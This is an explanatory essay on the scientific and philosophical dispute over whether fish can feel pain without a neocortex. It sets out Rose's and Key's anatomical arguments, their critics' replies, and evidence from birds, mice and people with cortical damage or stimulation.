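# Do Fish Feel Pain Without a Neocortex?

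## What the dispute over fish pain is about

Biologists, philosophers and animal welfare scientists disagree about whether fish feel pain. Nearly all of them agree that fish detect injury and respond to it. An injured fish may bolt, breathe faster or stop feeding. It can learn to avoid the place where it was injured, and painkillers weaken some of its reactions. The disagreement is over whether the fish feels anything when it detects and responds to injury.

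Some scientists doubt that fish feel pain because of their anatomy. Most researchers think that human pain depends on the neocortex ("cortex" for short), the outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, which has six layers of nerve cells in most areas. Fish have no neocortex. Some scientists conclude that fish feel nothing when injured, and others that a fish brain may produce pain in a different way.

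The dispute is about fish in general, but most of the evidence comes from teleosts, the largest group of bony fishes, and within that group from trout, goldfish and zebrafish. Brian Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, puts the number of fish species at about 30,000 and admits that his general claims involve "considerable extrapolation" from a few of them. The philosopher Colin Allen, who is much less sure than Key that fish feel nothing, likewise warns in *Fish Cognition and Consciousness* that very few fish species have been studied in a laboratory, although fish make up more than 60 per cent of known vertebrate species.

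### Detecting damage and feeling it

A noxious stimulus is one that damages tissue or threatens to, such as a cut, a burn or a drop of acid, whether or not it is felt. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of such stimuli, and it can happen without any feeling. *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise when the surgeon cuts. The patient's nervous system is processing the injury, but the patient feels nothing. Pain can also occur without nociception. After a stroke, some people have pain that no injury to the body is causing.

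The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definition most of the field uses, has since 2020 defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or one that resembles it. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, explain why the association replaced its 1979 definition. That version covered experiences "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require the ability to speak. A task force of 14 specialists first tried "perceived as such damage", but dropped it because critics pointed out that it could exclude the groups the revision was meant to include: newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most non-human animals. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted, made the more basic objection that the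 1979 definition confused what it is to be in pain with how others can tell.

Two of the six notes to the new definition bear directly on fish. Skeptics of fish pain can cite the note that activity in sensory neurons alone is not enough to infer pain, so a recording from a trout's nerve does not establish that the trout feels pain. Those who think fish feel pain can cite the note that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or a non-human animal.

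To feel pain, a creature needs phenomenal consciousness, which means having felt experience of any kind. In *The Neurobehavioral Nature of Fishes and the Question of Awareness and Pain* (2002), James Rose distinguishes moment-to-moment awareness of sensations from awareness of oneself as someone with a past and a future. Fish could feel pain without the second kind of awareness.

The human leg gives the clearest case of nociception without pain. After a complete spinal cord injury, a person feels nothing below the injury. Yet a noxious stimulus to the sole still makes the hip and knee bend and pull the foot away, because the nerve circuit runs from the skin to the spinal cord and directly back out to the muscles. *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* (2023) reports a test of this kind of response in 15 people with spinal injuries and 12 without. The researchers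 fired millisecond laser pulses at the volunteers' feet and lower legs, recorded their leg muscles, and asked them to rate the pain after every pulse. Depending on the spot, 70 to 77 per cent of the injured volunteers showed reflexes. Only nine of them had incomplete injuries, so some of the reflexes must have come from the six with complete injuries, none of whom reported any pain. The uninjured volunteers rated pulses to the sole more than three times as painful as the injured group did, but moved far less.

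Key uses the spinal leg to argue that reflexes are neither good evidence of pain nor a measure of it. He also cites zebrafish embryos, which twitch when touched about 21 hours after fertilisation, before the front of the forebrain has taken a distinct shape. Somewhat older embryos still swim away after a cut has separated the spinal cord from the brain.

The leg shows that withdrawal can happen without pain, but not that it happens without pain in a whole animal. *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain in Laboratory Animals* (2009), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, points out that withdrawal and pain generally go together in uninjured people. A fish's flinch is therefore very weak evidence either way, and the argument has to be based on more complicated behaviour or on the brain.

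### From skin to cortex, and how far a fish follows

In a mammal, an injury signal starts at nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. Two kinds of fibre carry the signal to the spinal cord. A-delta fibres are thin and insulated, and in humans they produce the fast, sharp pain that comes first. C fibres are thinner and uninsulated, and produce the slow burn or ache that follows. Both connect to nerve cells in the rear part of the spinal cord. From there, some connections lead to motor neurons and produce the withdrawal reflex, others alter heart rate and blood pressure, and the rest lead to the brain.

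In the brain, the signal reaches the brainstem, which connects the spinal cord to the rest of the brain, controls breathing and arousal, and can strengthen or weaken signals from the cord. The signal also reaches the thalamus, a structure deep in the forebrain that relays it to several areas of the cortex. Some of these areas help identify where the injury is and how strong the stimulus was. Others, including the insular, prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortices, seem to have more to do with how bad the pain feels.

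A trout's nervous system matches the early stages of this route well and the later stages poorly. Its skin has nociceptors. Teleosts have plenty of A-delta fibres but few C fibres, and sceptics cite that shortage as a separate argument. Their spinal circuits are similar to human ones, according to the National Research Council. Fish also have a brainstem and a thalamus, although the onward connections to the forebrain differ from a mammal's. They lack the neocortex, the last stage, but they have a pallium, the upper part of the telencephalon, which is the front part of the forebrain. Every vertebrate has a pallium, and in mammals it gives rise to the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The teleost pallium folds outward as it develops, instead of bulging and folding inward as a mammal's does, and never forms the six-layered sheet of the neocortex.

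Signals from a fish's body do reach the telencephalon. In an experiment Key cites, researchers electrically stimulated the tails of Atlantic salmon and recorded a response there. Key objects that nobody showed which part of the telencephalon was responding, and the experimenters themselves considered such activity necessary for pain but not enough to prove it.

### The same part, or the same job

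People who ask whether the fish pallium is "the same" as cortex may be asking whether the two are homologous or whether they are analogous. Homologous structures are alike because they descend from one structure in a common ancestor, while analogous structures are alike in function or organisation for some other reason. A bat's wing is homologous to a human arm, although only the wing is used for flight. Both have the same upper-arm bone, pair of forearm bones and set of fingers, inherited from an early four-limbed animal. A bat's wing is analogous to a butterfly's because both keep the animal in the air and the last common ancestor of bats and butterflies had no wings.

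A region of the fish pallium could share an evolutionary origin with the neocortex but function quite differently, or it could perform some of the same functions without sharing that origin. Establishing homology would therefore not settle whether fish feel pain. Key accepts that the dorsal part of the fish pallium is homologous to the neocortex but still denies that fish feel anything.

Allen uses sleep to show how easily anatomy can decide such a question in advance. If sleep is defined as slow electrical waves in the cortex, then fish never sleep, because they have no cortex. But zebrafish that researchers keep awake make up the lost rest afterwards, as sleep-deprived mammals do. Allen objects that the cortical definition answers an empirical question by looking at mammals. This objection applies less obviously to pain, because rest can be measured through behaviour and feeling may not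 be.

### The argument in three lines

The case against fish pain, stripped of its supporting detail, runs:

1. Whatever feels pain has a neocortex.
2. Fish have no neocortex.
3. So fish feel no pain.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to deny one of them. Some critics reject line 1 outright and hold that some creatures without a neocortex do feel pain. A more cautious critic accepts line 1 only for humans, on the grounds that human pain depends on the cortex but other brains might produce pain differently. Rose would have trouble resisting this second reply, because he warns that human nature is a misleading basis for generalising to very different species, and line 1 generalises from human brains to all others.

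The argument's defenders hold a more qualified version of it. Rose writes that fish lack the relevant cortical regions "or any functional equivalent", and Key grants feelings to birds, which have no neocortex either. Their first premise is therefore something like "whatever feels pain has a neocortex or a structure that does the same job". This is easier to believe, but it makes line 2 harder to establish, because somebody has to show that fish lack not only a neocortex but also any other structure that does its job.

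The cases in the following sections bear on different lines. Line 1 rests on a claim about layered tissue, which can be tested directly in people and animals with damaged or missing cortex. Multiple realization, the thesis that one kind of mental state can come from different kinds of physical structure, challenges line 1 on general grounds. The participants have also applied the same criteria to machines, which have no tissue. Line 2 depends on the comparison between the fish pallium and the mammalian forebrain.

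The experiments on injured trout, and on goldfish that have lost their forebrains or must weigh harm against other goals, test the conclusion in line 3, that fish do not feel pain. If they give good evidence of pain, that conclusion is false and so is at least one premise. The shortage of C fibres in fish is a separate reason to believe line 3, and it would still apply if the cortex argument failed. Lawmakers have had to choose a policy while these questions remain unsettled.

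### Who has argued what, 2002 to 2026

- 2002: Rose, a zoologist at the University of Wyoming, publishes the argument that fish cannot feel pain because they lack the necessary cortex.
- 2003: Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle, working in Scotland, report nociceptors in rainbow trout, and hours of changed behaviour after injections of acid or bee venom into the lips.
- 2004: Braithwaite and Huntingford (2004), in *Fish and welfare*, answer Rose with the new findings on receptors and with evidence of what fish can learn.
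- 2009: Michel Cabanac and colleagues propose that consciousness began with the early amniotes, the group that includes reptiles, birds and mammals, which leaves fish out. In the same year the National Research Council's committee advises treating all vertebrates as capable of pain.
- 2010: Braithwaite, in her book *Do Fish Feel Pain?*, maintains that the evidence for fish is as good as the evidence for birds and mammals.
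- 2012: The biologist Helmut Segner and the philosopher Markus Wild introduce a report for EKAH (2012), the Swiss federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, in the hope of giving political and legal debate a scientific basis.
- 2014: Rose et al. (2014) attack the methods of the fish experiments and reject "more than a simple reflex" as a test for pain. Key's paper follows in December.
- 2020: IASP adopts the definition that drops the apparent demand for speech.
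- 2026: In a popular article, Emam and Patil (2026), in *Researchers are finding evidence that fish feel pain*, report that many researchers now consider the case strong. They give no count of opinion, and the sceptics have not withdrawn.

### How many fish the answer concerns

Fishcount, a British fish welfare group, estimates that fisheries caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. About half were used to make fishmeal and oil. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. The two estimates add up to between 1.2 and 2.4 trillion fish a year, though they cover different periods.

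The range is wide because governments report catches by weight. The researchers divide the tonnage of each species by a typical body weight, so a small error in the weight of a small, heavily fished species moves the total by billions. The researchers campaign for better treatment of fish, which is a reason to look closely at their assumptions, but both estimates passed peer review and the tonnages are official. The wild figure also leaves out many fish, including illegal catches, fish thrown back, and fish that die in lost or abandoned gear, according to Justine Butler's *Wild-caught fish numbers*.

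If fish feel pain, the way they die is an enormous welfare problem, and so are many ordinary practices in farms, laboratories and sport fishing. If they do not, the money and effort spent on sparing them pain would do more good elsewhere. The National Research Council's committee judged that mistaking real pain for mere nociception would be far worse than the opposite mistake, and that the danger was grave enough to justify giving every vertebrate the benefit of the doubt.

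Even Rose thinks that avoiding the injuries fish can get from their strong, unconscious stress responses is a proper aim of fish welfare. On his view, a fisherman who lets a catch suffocate on deck may be physically harming the fish, but they do not suffer.

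## The claim that pain needs layered cortex

Rose distrusts judgments about fish based on their behaviour, because people tend to read their own feelings into other animals. He starts instead from a principle he counts among the best established in neuroscience: what an animal can perceive or experience depends on specific, identifiable structures in its nervous system. Bats that navigate by echo have regions of auditory cortex for processing the returning sounds, and mammals that do not echolocate lack those regions. Humans have an enlarged area of motor cortex for the fingers and thumb. Nobody can observe a fish's experience, but anatomists can examine its brain, and Rose thinks this avoids the risk of projecting human feelings onto fish.

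### Rose's argument from the human brain

Most of what a human brain does never reaches awareness. Without our noticing, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the forebrain, adjusts heart rate and blood pressure, and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls posture and movement. Rose holds that the same is true of all activity confined to regions below the cortex, and he cites patients who lose awareness when large parts of the cortex fail. He compares consciousness to a computer monitor, which displays some of what the computer is doing. The computer runs just as well with the monitor off, and a fish, in this comparison, is a computer that never had one.

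People report their experiences through speech and deliberate movement, which depend on the cortex. If they report no activity in the hypothalamus, this shows only that the parts of the brain responsible for reporting have no access to it, not what an animal experiences if its brain never had a cortex.

Rose admits that researchers do not fully understand why the cortex should matter so much. He follows the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, who think that consciousness needs brain activity that is widespread, coordinated in time, and varied across regions at any moment. The human cortex can sustain such activity because its areas connect densely with one another and with the thalamus, and because it has enough tissue for many regions to specialise. Layers play little part in this explanation. The anterior cingulate cortex, which Rose thinks is especially important for the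 unpleasantness of pain, has five layers instead of six, but he counts it as neocortex for simplicity.

Rose considers whether fish might produce consciousness by a different neurological process, and rejects the idea mainly on evolutionary grounds. He argues that vertebrates tend to use the same neural structures for the functions they share. The lower brainstem controls breathing in all vertebrates, for example, and the spinal cord and brainstem generate the movements of both swimming and walking. He argues that a fundamentally new ability, such as human language, requires new or greatly altered tissue, and he puts conscious pain in the same category. He compares believing that fish feel pain to believing that a desktop computer from 1982 could run Windows and search the internet without any extra hardware.

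Much depends on whether pain is particular to some species, like language, or shared across vertebrates, like breathing. Every vertebrate risks injury, so pain could be a solution to a shared problem, and Rose's own rule would then predict that it relies on an old part of the brain that vertebrates share. Rose answers that nociception already deals with injury, and that everything a fish does can be explained without awareness. That may be true, but it makes his argument from anatomy depend on an argument about behaviour, although he did not want to start from behaviour.

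Rose's criterion also leads him to conclude that experience resembling a human's would be "extremely improbable for the great majority of mammals". He writes that, for a given body size, humans have 145 times more neocortex than the most primitive mammals. He thinks the part most essential to consciousness is the association cortex, which is not devoted to any single sense or to movement, and which makes up only a small share of the neocortex in most mammals. Anyone who is sure that a rat or a dog feels pain can take this as a reason to doubt the criterion, or can read Rose's conclusion narrowly. He says the issue of greatest concern is whether fish suffer in a way that resembles human suffering, and a fish could fail that test and still have a simpler kind of pain.

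### Key's principle that structure determines function

Key, who studies brain growth and regeneration at the University of Queensland, turned Rose's general point into a list of anatomical requirements. In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), he bases the list on a principle from bioengineering, that structure determines function. His examples hold from fish to humans. Smell depends on glomeruli, small round clusters of nerve connections in the olfactory bulbs. Turning the eyes or body towards something seen depends on the optic tectum, a layered structure in the midbrain. Locomotion depends on spinal cord circuits that generate a rhythm.

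He then identifies the region of the human brain directly responsible for feeling painful stimuli, lists its main structural features, and treats them as "biomarkers" that can be checked for in a fish. The paper appeared in the journal *Animal Sentience* and drew more than 40 published replies from other researchers.

Key claims that *only* brains with the listed features can support pain. If that is true, his conclusion about fish follows, so the psychologist Jennifer Mather is not quite fair when she calls the reasoning invalid because "if a then b" does not mean "if not a, then not b". But the word "only" is hard to support. Key's examples show that olfactory bulbs, tecta and spinal circuits each do the same job in every vertebrate that has them, not that nothing else could do it. Manzotti, a professor of psychology in Milan, makes the more general objection that we cannot infer what is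 necessary in every organism from what happens to be necessary in mammals.

*No cortex, no cry* (Dinets, 2016) makes the same objection more mockingly. Dinets writes that if we may extrapolate from mammalian structures in this way, then crickets are deaf because they have no eardrums like ours, birds cannot eat solid food because they have no teeth, and fish cannot move because they have no legs.

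In *Going beyond just-so stories*, a reply to his first round of critics, Key (2016) responds to Manzotti's remark that bats fly without feathers. He argues that we should first work out how feathers produce flight, then look for whatever structures do this in bats. He adds that birds and bats fly very differently because their anatomies differ. This is a good answer to people who treat the brain as a black box, but it doesn't support his conclusion that fish don't feel pain. Bats still fly, so if fish are to humans as bats are to birds, we should expect fish pain to be unlike human pain, but we have no reason yet to expect it to be missing.

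Key's argument is stronger when he asks for a mechanism. Yew-Kwang Ng had pointed out that different structures can do the same job, as propellers and jet engines both move aircraft. Key asks which structure in the fish brainstem would do the cortex's job, and how. None of the critics he was answering had proposed a circuit.

### The features on Key's list

In a 2014 paper, Key argued that a vertebrate cannot feel anything unless it has all five of these features of the mammalian cortex "or their functionally analogous counterparts": separate sensory areas, topographic maps, layers, columns containing smaller minicolumns, and strong local and long-distance connections.

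The cortex has separate sensory areas, each of which processes a particular kind of information. Key cites an estimate of about 200 areas in the human cortex, and vision alone uses more than a dozen. Painful and painless stimuli activate different places in the second somatosensory area, one of the regions that process signals from the body. Key thinks this kind of separation is part of what makes a burn feel different from a touch.

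In a topographic map, neighbouring points on the body send signals to neighbouring points in the brain. The primary somatosensory cortex has a map of the whole skin. The size of a body part's map affects how sensitive that part is, and the spacing of the nerve cells allows finer discrimination. Painful stimuli are also mapped there, as well as in the second somatosensory area and the insula. Heat and pinprick are mapped to more distinct places in those two regions than in the primary area, so Key suggests that the two regions help to tell one quality of pain from another.

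Body maps may contribute more to locating an injury than to suffering from it. In Rose's description, the route to the areas that locate an injury preserves the body map, but the main route to the areas behind the suffering does not. Rose and Key do not completely disagree, because Rose includes the insula among the regions for unpleasantness and Key reports a map in it. Still, a creature could plausibly have pain that it cannot locate. Dinets makes the related point that a fish has no hands to scratch a bite or pull out a parasite, so in most cases it can only flee, and pain would be useful to it just by making it flee harder.

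Layers are sheets of similar nerve cells lying one above another. Key explains their value largely by how they help a growing brain wire itself. If two kinds of cell are scattered at random through a region, an incoming fibre that must connect with only one kind has to find it by trial and error and will make mistakes. If all the cells of that kind lie in one layer, a few chemical signals can guide the fibre there precisely. The neocortex receives two large sets of fibres, one from the thalamus and one from elsewhere in the cortex, and they end in different layers. Layers therefore make the right connections easier to form, but this explanation doesn't rule out the same connections forming without them.

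Columns run at right angles to the layers. In the somatosensory cortex of primates, a column is about 0.4 millimetres wide, and all its cells respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as light touch, from the same patch of the body. Each column contains minicolumns, which are about a tenth as wide and have 80 to 100 cells each. Key thinks minicolumns produce concentrated bursts of activity that stand out from the brain's background noise, and that links between neighbouring minicolumns begin to join the separate properties of a stimulus into a whole.

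Long-range connections carry signals in both directions between cortical areas that process different aspects of a stimulus, and Key thinks these loops are essential for any conscious experience. He cites experiments on human vision that used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse through the skull briefly disturbs a patch of cortex. Disturbing the signals that return from higher visual areas to the primary visual cortex impaired volunteers' awareness of what they were seeing.

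These visual experiments are the best evidence for any item on the list, because the volunteers could say whether they had seen something. For the other features, most of Key's evidence concerns how well a brain sorts and locates stimuli. His conclusion about fish also concerns sorting, since he argues that the fish pallium cannot separate the senses sharply enough for "distinct feelings for different sensory modalities" to arise. But an animal that cannot tell a burn from a cut might still feel something bad.

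### One signal through the layers

The features work together, and the easiest way to see how is to follow a single signal, from a fingertip on a hot pan, say:

1. The spinal cord passes the signal to the thalamus, and the thalamus sends it to the primary somatosensory cortex. Most of the fibres from the thalamus end in layer 4, in the middle of the sheet.
2. Cells in layer 4 excite cells above them in layers 2 and 3, which researchers usually treat as one layer and write as 2/3. Fibres from other cortical areas also arrive in the upper layers, so the new signal can combine there with information from elsewhere.
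3. Layer 2/3 passes the signal down to layer 5.
4. Shortly afterwards, layer 5 sends activity back up to layer 2/3.

Step 4 makes the circuit a loop. Before that, the signal only moves forward from one stage of processing to the next. Key thinks the cortex's function depends on the ability of minicolumns to switch rapidly between this forward flow and feedback.

The evidence for the sequence comes from recordings in the temporal cortex of awake monkeys responding to learned cues, not from studies of pain. In another experiment that Key cites, cells in layers 2/3 and 5 of the prefrontal cortex fired together while monkeys made decisions. The researchers then stimulated layer 5 with patterns of activity recorded when the animals succeeded, and the monkeys became more accurate on tasks where they often went wrong. So the loop helps monkeys choose correctly, but these experiments don't show whether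 it helps them feel anything. Key himself insists, when he discusses fish, that an animal can behave in complex ways without feeling.

The standard circuit also does not describe some of the regions that neuroscientists connect most closely with the unpleasantness of pain. The circuit begins in layer 4, which the five-layered anterior cingulate cortex lacks. The "agranular" insular cortex has no proper layer 4 either, and Key reports that injecting morphine there weakens rats' reactions to an irritant. These regions have layers and loops of their own, but signals from the thalamus must enter them in a different way.

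### Amplification and integration

Besides the anatomical features on the list, Key requires that the activity running through them show what he calls signal amplification and global integration. *Fish and Consciousness* (Cocks, 2015), a blog post about Key's argument, describes human pain on this view as activity in a "dynamic core" of cortical areas that includes somatosensory cortex.

Amplification makes a signal strong enough to stand out from the brain's other activity. The bursts from minicolumns would do some of this, and attention can do more. Integration combines the activity of widely separated areas, which Key attributes to the loops between them. Without integration, one region might register that something is hot and another that it is on the left hand, but there would be no single experience of a burnt left hand.

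Key acknowledges that two of his opponents, Braithwaite and the philosopher Paula Droege, agreed that amplification and integration are essential to consciousness. He objects that they then assumed the fish brain can perform both. This disagreement is much narrower than the one over cortex, because both sides require the same two functions, and researchers could look for them by recording from a fish's brain.

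Key grants that the midbrain and hindbrain of some fish contain separate sensory regions, layers and column-like modules. He rules these structures out as a basis for pain because they lack the local and long-range pathways, forward and back, that would bind information together. Since layers and columns don't distinguish mammals from these fish, his argument depends almost entirely on the connections.

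Key also dismisses the optic tectum because fish still startle after it has been removed. He concludes that the tectum is not needed for responding to stimuli on the body and "certainly does not possess novel circuitry responsible for pain". The conclusion about pain does not follow, because a fish could keep startling after losing any feeling its tectum had helped to produce, just as the paralysed leg in Key's own example still pulls away.

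### Mice without Pax6 in the cortex

Key cites an experiment in which researchers selectively deleted Pax6, a gene that helps to organise the developing brain, in the cortex of mice. The cortical layers formed abnormally, and the mice had neurological deficits similar to those of people with only one working copy of the gene. Key calls this strong experimental evidence that layering is important to how the cortex functions. He adds that several human brain disorders involve faulty layers and harm brain function.

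The evidence supports that claim, but the argument that pain needs layered cortex requires a stronger one. Key does not report that the mice lost the ability to feel pain, or that anyone tested for it. If anything, the human comparison is evidence against the stronger claim. People with one working copy of Pax6 commonly have eye abnormalities and may have other difficulties, but they are conscious and feel pain. Malformed layers may therefore impair the brain without abolishing pain.

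The deletion also affects more than the order of the layers, because the gene sets out the plan of the developing cortex. A deficit in these mice could therefore come from missing cells or altered connections. A better test would use animals whose cortex had normal numbers of cells and normal connections but no orderly layers. The researchers would also need a measure of pain that does not reduce to reflexes, and by Key's standards hardly any such measure exists for an animal that cannot speak. Key could reply that mice that behaved normally did so without feeling, and his critics could blame abnormal behaviour on something other than a loss of feeling. The experiment would settle whether layers are necessary for pain-related behaviour, but any conclusion about feeling would still rest on an assumption.

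### Why Key makes an exception for birds

A bird's pallium consists largely of clusters of cells and lacks the six layers of a neocortex. Yet some birds have mental abilities that rival those of primates, and several scientists have concluded from this that consciousness does not require layers.

Key, by contrast, argues that the bird pallium has the required organisation in another form. Its distinct regions act like the layers of the neocortex, and column-like units spanning these regions process sensation and movement. The bird pallium also has separate areas, topographic maps and strong interconnections. He concluded in 2014 that birds therefore appear to possess "the necessary neural machinery for phenomenal consciousness".

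| Feature | Bird pallium | Fish pallium | Midbrain and hindbrain of some fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensory areas | Yes | No, visual signals spread diffusely | Yes |
| Topographic maps | Yes | No | Key does not say |
| Layers | Not as such, but separate regions act like layers | No | Yes |
| Columns | Column-like units | No evidence of them | Column-like units |
| Strong local and long-range connections | Yes | Not between mapped areas | No |

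Sneddon and her colleague Matthew Leach consider the exception illogical. They point out that Key does not deny that birds feel pain, though he accepts that bird brains differ greatly from human brains. Yet he denies that fish, whose brains also differ, feel pain. Sneddon and Leach also accuse him of treating certain kinds of data as evidence of pain in mammals while discounting the same kinds from fish.

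The accusation about birds is too strong. Key treats birds and fish differently because he thinks the bird pallium has equivalents of the cortical features and the fish pallium does not, which is consistent if he is right about the anatomy. Sneddon and Leach are more persuasive when they argue that gaps in current knowledge are no evidence that fish feel nothing. Some of the table's entries for fish record a positive finding, such as the diffuse spread of visual signals. Others record only a lack of evidence, as with the fine circuits that would correspond to minicolumns, and that lack means little until someone has searched for them thoroughly.

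The history of research on birds is a reason for caution here. Key notes that anatomists have revised the classic view of the bird forebrain and now assign to the pallium regions they once placed outside it. Someone who had applied his list to birds before that revision would probably have concluded that birds feel nothing, even though bird brains were the same then as they are now.

Key's later statements about birds are also more guarded. In his 2016 reply, he quotes his own requirement that a vertebrate have "all of the following neuroanatomical features" and then says that birds appear to have "some" of them. Having only some would not meet a requirement for every feature or its equivalent.

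In the same paper, Key offers new evidence from hearing. When monkeys and mice call, the motor cortex sends the auditory cortex a copy of the command, which dampens the response to the animal's own voice. Songbirds have a similar link between the motor and auditory parts of the pallium, which they use in learning to sing. A second study found that the bird's auditory pallium processes sound in stages, much as a mammal's auditory cortex does. Key sees these results as encouraging signs that similar wiring predicts similar functions. But he says they do not address whether a songbird is aware of its song, and that researchers still have to find out whether these regions support global integration and amplification. He is more willing to leave that question open for birds than for fish, although nobody has shown that either group has these two functions.

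### Striedter's objection and Key's reply

In *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, the neuroscientist Georg Striedter (2016) takes neither side. He notes that scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from essentially the same data, and he suspects that some of them brought strong prior beliefs to it. He thinks both camps have overstated their cases and that the debate cannot be settled yet.

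His specific objection, as Key recounts it, is that the same brain region can do different things in different species. A fish can swim after losing its whole telencephalon, while a primate with damage to its motor cortex is paralysed, so lower parts of the brain evidently control movement in fish but not in primates. Perhaps lower parts of the brain also produce pain in fish.

Key replies that Striedter has misread the anatomy. He says that in all vertebrates, the rhythm of locomotion comes from circuits called central pattern generators, some of which are in the spinal cord and brainstem. A cat or dog with a severed spinal cord can still make stepping movements if a harness supports its weight. These circuits have kept the same location and function across vertebrates, but species differ in how much the higher parts of the brain control them.

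This is a convincing account of locomotion, but it leaves intact the part of Striedter's point that matters for pain, which is that damage to the cortex can take away from a primate an ability that a fish has without a cortex. A scientist who knew only about paralysed patients might reasonably have concluded that deliberate movement requires a motor cortex, and would have been wrong about fish. Rose likewise observes that mammals have come to depend more heavily on their cerebral hemispheres than fish do, even for behaviour that circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord generate. Human pain could depend on the cortex for the same reason, if the cortex took over or came to control something that older regions once did alone. Striedter's example does not show that this happened with pain, but it does show that losing an ability through cortical damage is a poor guide to which animals have that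 ability.

Key also says that many commentators misread him as claiming that any animal without a human cortex cannot feel pain. He replies that he set out the structures humans need to feel pain, and never claimed that only humans have them or that having them is enough.

This answers some criticisms, such as the suggestion that Key must deny pain to birds, but it doesn't answer Manzotti's. A test made up only of necessary conditions can rule animals out but can't show that they feel pain, so a bird that passes may still not feel it. The argument then depends on whether the conditions really are necessary, and for which animals. Studies of people can show what people need to feel pain, but not necessarily what other animals need. Segner (2016) doubts that pain requires a cortex as elaborate as the human one, since structures and functions are more likely to have evolved gradually than to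 have appeared all at once. He asks what Key would say about mammals whose cortex is less specialised than ours.

Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, agrees with Key's conclusion but thinks that anatomy cannot establish it without a view about what pain is. He writes that circuits below the cortex might give a fish an immediate, "raw" kind of pain. The need for a cortex becomes obvious only if pain means an explicitly felt experience, a state of knowing that one is in pain. This is a large concession, because most people who worry about fish on the deck of a trawler are worrying about the raw kind.

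### How far the criterion rests on shared descent

Key's principle makes his argument look like an argument from homology. Olfactory bulbs, tecta and spinal circuits descend from structures in a common ancestor and have kept their functions. If pain happens in the cortex, the place to look for it in fish is the corresponding part of the brain.

Key requires a likeness to the neocortex in wiring and activity, however the animal came by it. The dorsal part of the fish pallium fails his test because of how it is organised, although it is homologous to the neocortex. Birds pass, or might pass, because their pallium is organised in the right way, and Key's clause about "functionally analogous counterparts" does not require that the organisation come from a common ancestor. Some of his evidence on birds does concern inherited similarity, since one study he cites argues that cell types in birds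 and mammals are homologous. When he describes the auditory circuits in 2016, however, he calls them "structurally analogous microcircuits".

Key appeals to shared descent again when he considers regions outside the pallium. He argues that the midbrain and hindbrain evolved for other purposes, so it would be "incongruent with evolutionary biology" for them to produce pain as well. This presumption is sensible for functions that can be observed, such as turning towards a target, but much weaker for feeling, because a region could contribute to feeling while performing its known functions, and nobody has an independent way to check whether it does.

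By Key's wording, a fish without a cortex or layers could still feel pain, provided that some part of its brain amplified and combined signals as the human cortex does. He believes that no part of a fish's brain does so. For the pallium, that belief depends on how completely anatomists have described it, and their description of the bird pallium has already changed considerably.

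## People and animals with damaged or missing cortex

Key's list of features describes a healthy human cortex, and it can rule out pain in fish only if people need that cortex to feel pain. Key has called the cortex "necessary and sufficient for the feeling of pain in humans". Shriver thinks this claim goes beyond the evidence (*Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, 2016).

The usual evidence that the cortex produces pain comes from brain scans. When volunteers feel pain, activity increases in a group of regions called the "pain matrix", which includes the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the somatosensory areas. In *Where is pain in the brain?*, Devor (2016) accepts that injury signals reach the cortex but denies that scans show it producing pain. He points out that the cerebellum also becomes more active, yet nobody thinks pain happens there,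 because damage to the cerebellum does not abolish pain. Devor suggests that the cerebellum receives injury signals because it coordinates movement, and an injury can change how we move. For example, a tennis player who steps on a nail while running for the ball will swing differently.

To find out whether the cortex produces pain, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the pain.

### How strong a pain is and how bad it feels

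Pain has a sensory side, which includes its strength, its location and whether it burns or stabs, and an affective side, which is how unpleasant it is. Researchers who want volunteers to rate the two separately sometimes compare pain to a radio, explaining that how loud the sound is differs from how much it bothers the listener.

Brain damage can reduce the unpleasantness of pain while sparing the sensation, or the reverse. In 1928 Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body but was indifferent to noxious stimuli. According to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, doctors have reported about 30 cases of this condition, called pain asymbolia. Something similar can follow surgery on the frontal lobes or the cingulate cortex. Devor reports that after such operations, some chronic pain patients say the pain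 hurts as much as ever but they no longer care. Ploner and colleagues described the reverse in 1999, in a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex who felt the unpleasantness of pain without the usual sensation.

The unpleasantness of pain matters most for fish welfare, since an animal can suffer from pain it cannot locate. Damage to the insula and anterior cingulate is therefore a better test of the cortex argument than damage to the areas used to locate an injury.

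### Electrical stimulation of the cortex

Before operating on a patient with epilepsy, surgeons often pass small currents through the brain to learn what each part does, while the patient is awake and describes what happens. A current in the visual cortex makes people see lights or patterns. In the auditory cortex it makes them hear sounds, and in the somatosensory cortex it makes them feel a touch that does not hurt. The currents rarely cause pain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield mapped the cortex in this way for more than 20 years, and his patients reported pain at only about 1 per cent of sites, although many of the sites he stimulated were in the pain matrix.

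Penfield worked mainly on the surface of the brain. Doctors later repeated the search with electrodes implanted deep in every lobe. Over 12 years they delivered 4,160 stimulations to 164 patients, and 1.4 per cent of the stimulations caused pain. All the sites that produced pain were in the posterior insula or the neighbouring part of the parietal operculum, the flap of cortex that covers it. Only about 10 per cent of the responses there were painful. The doctors never produced pain by stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex or the anterior cingulate.

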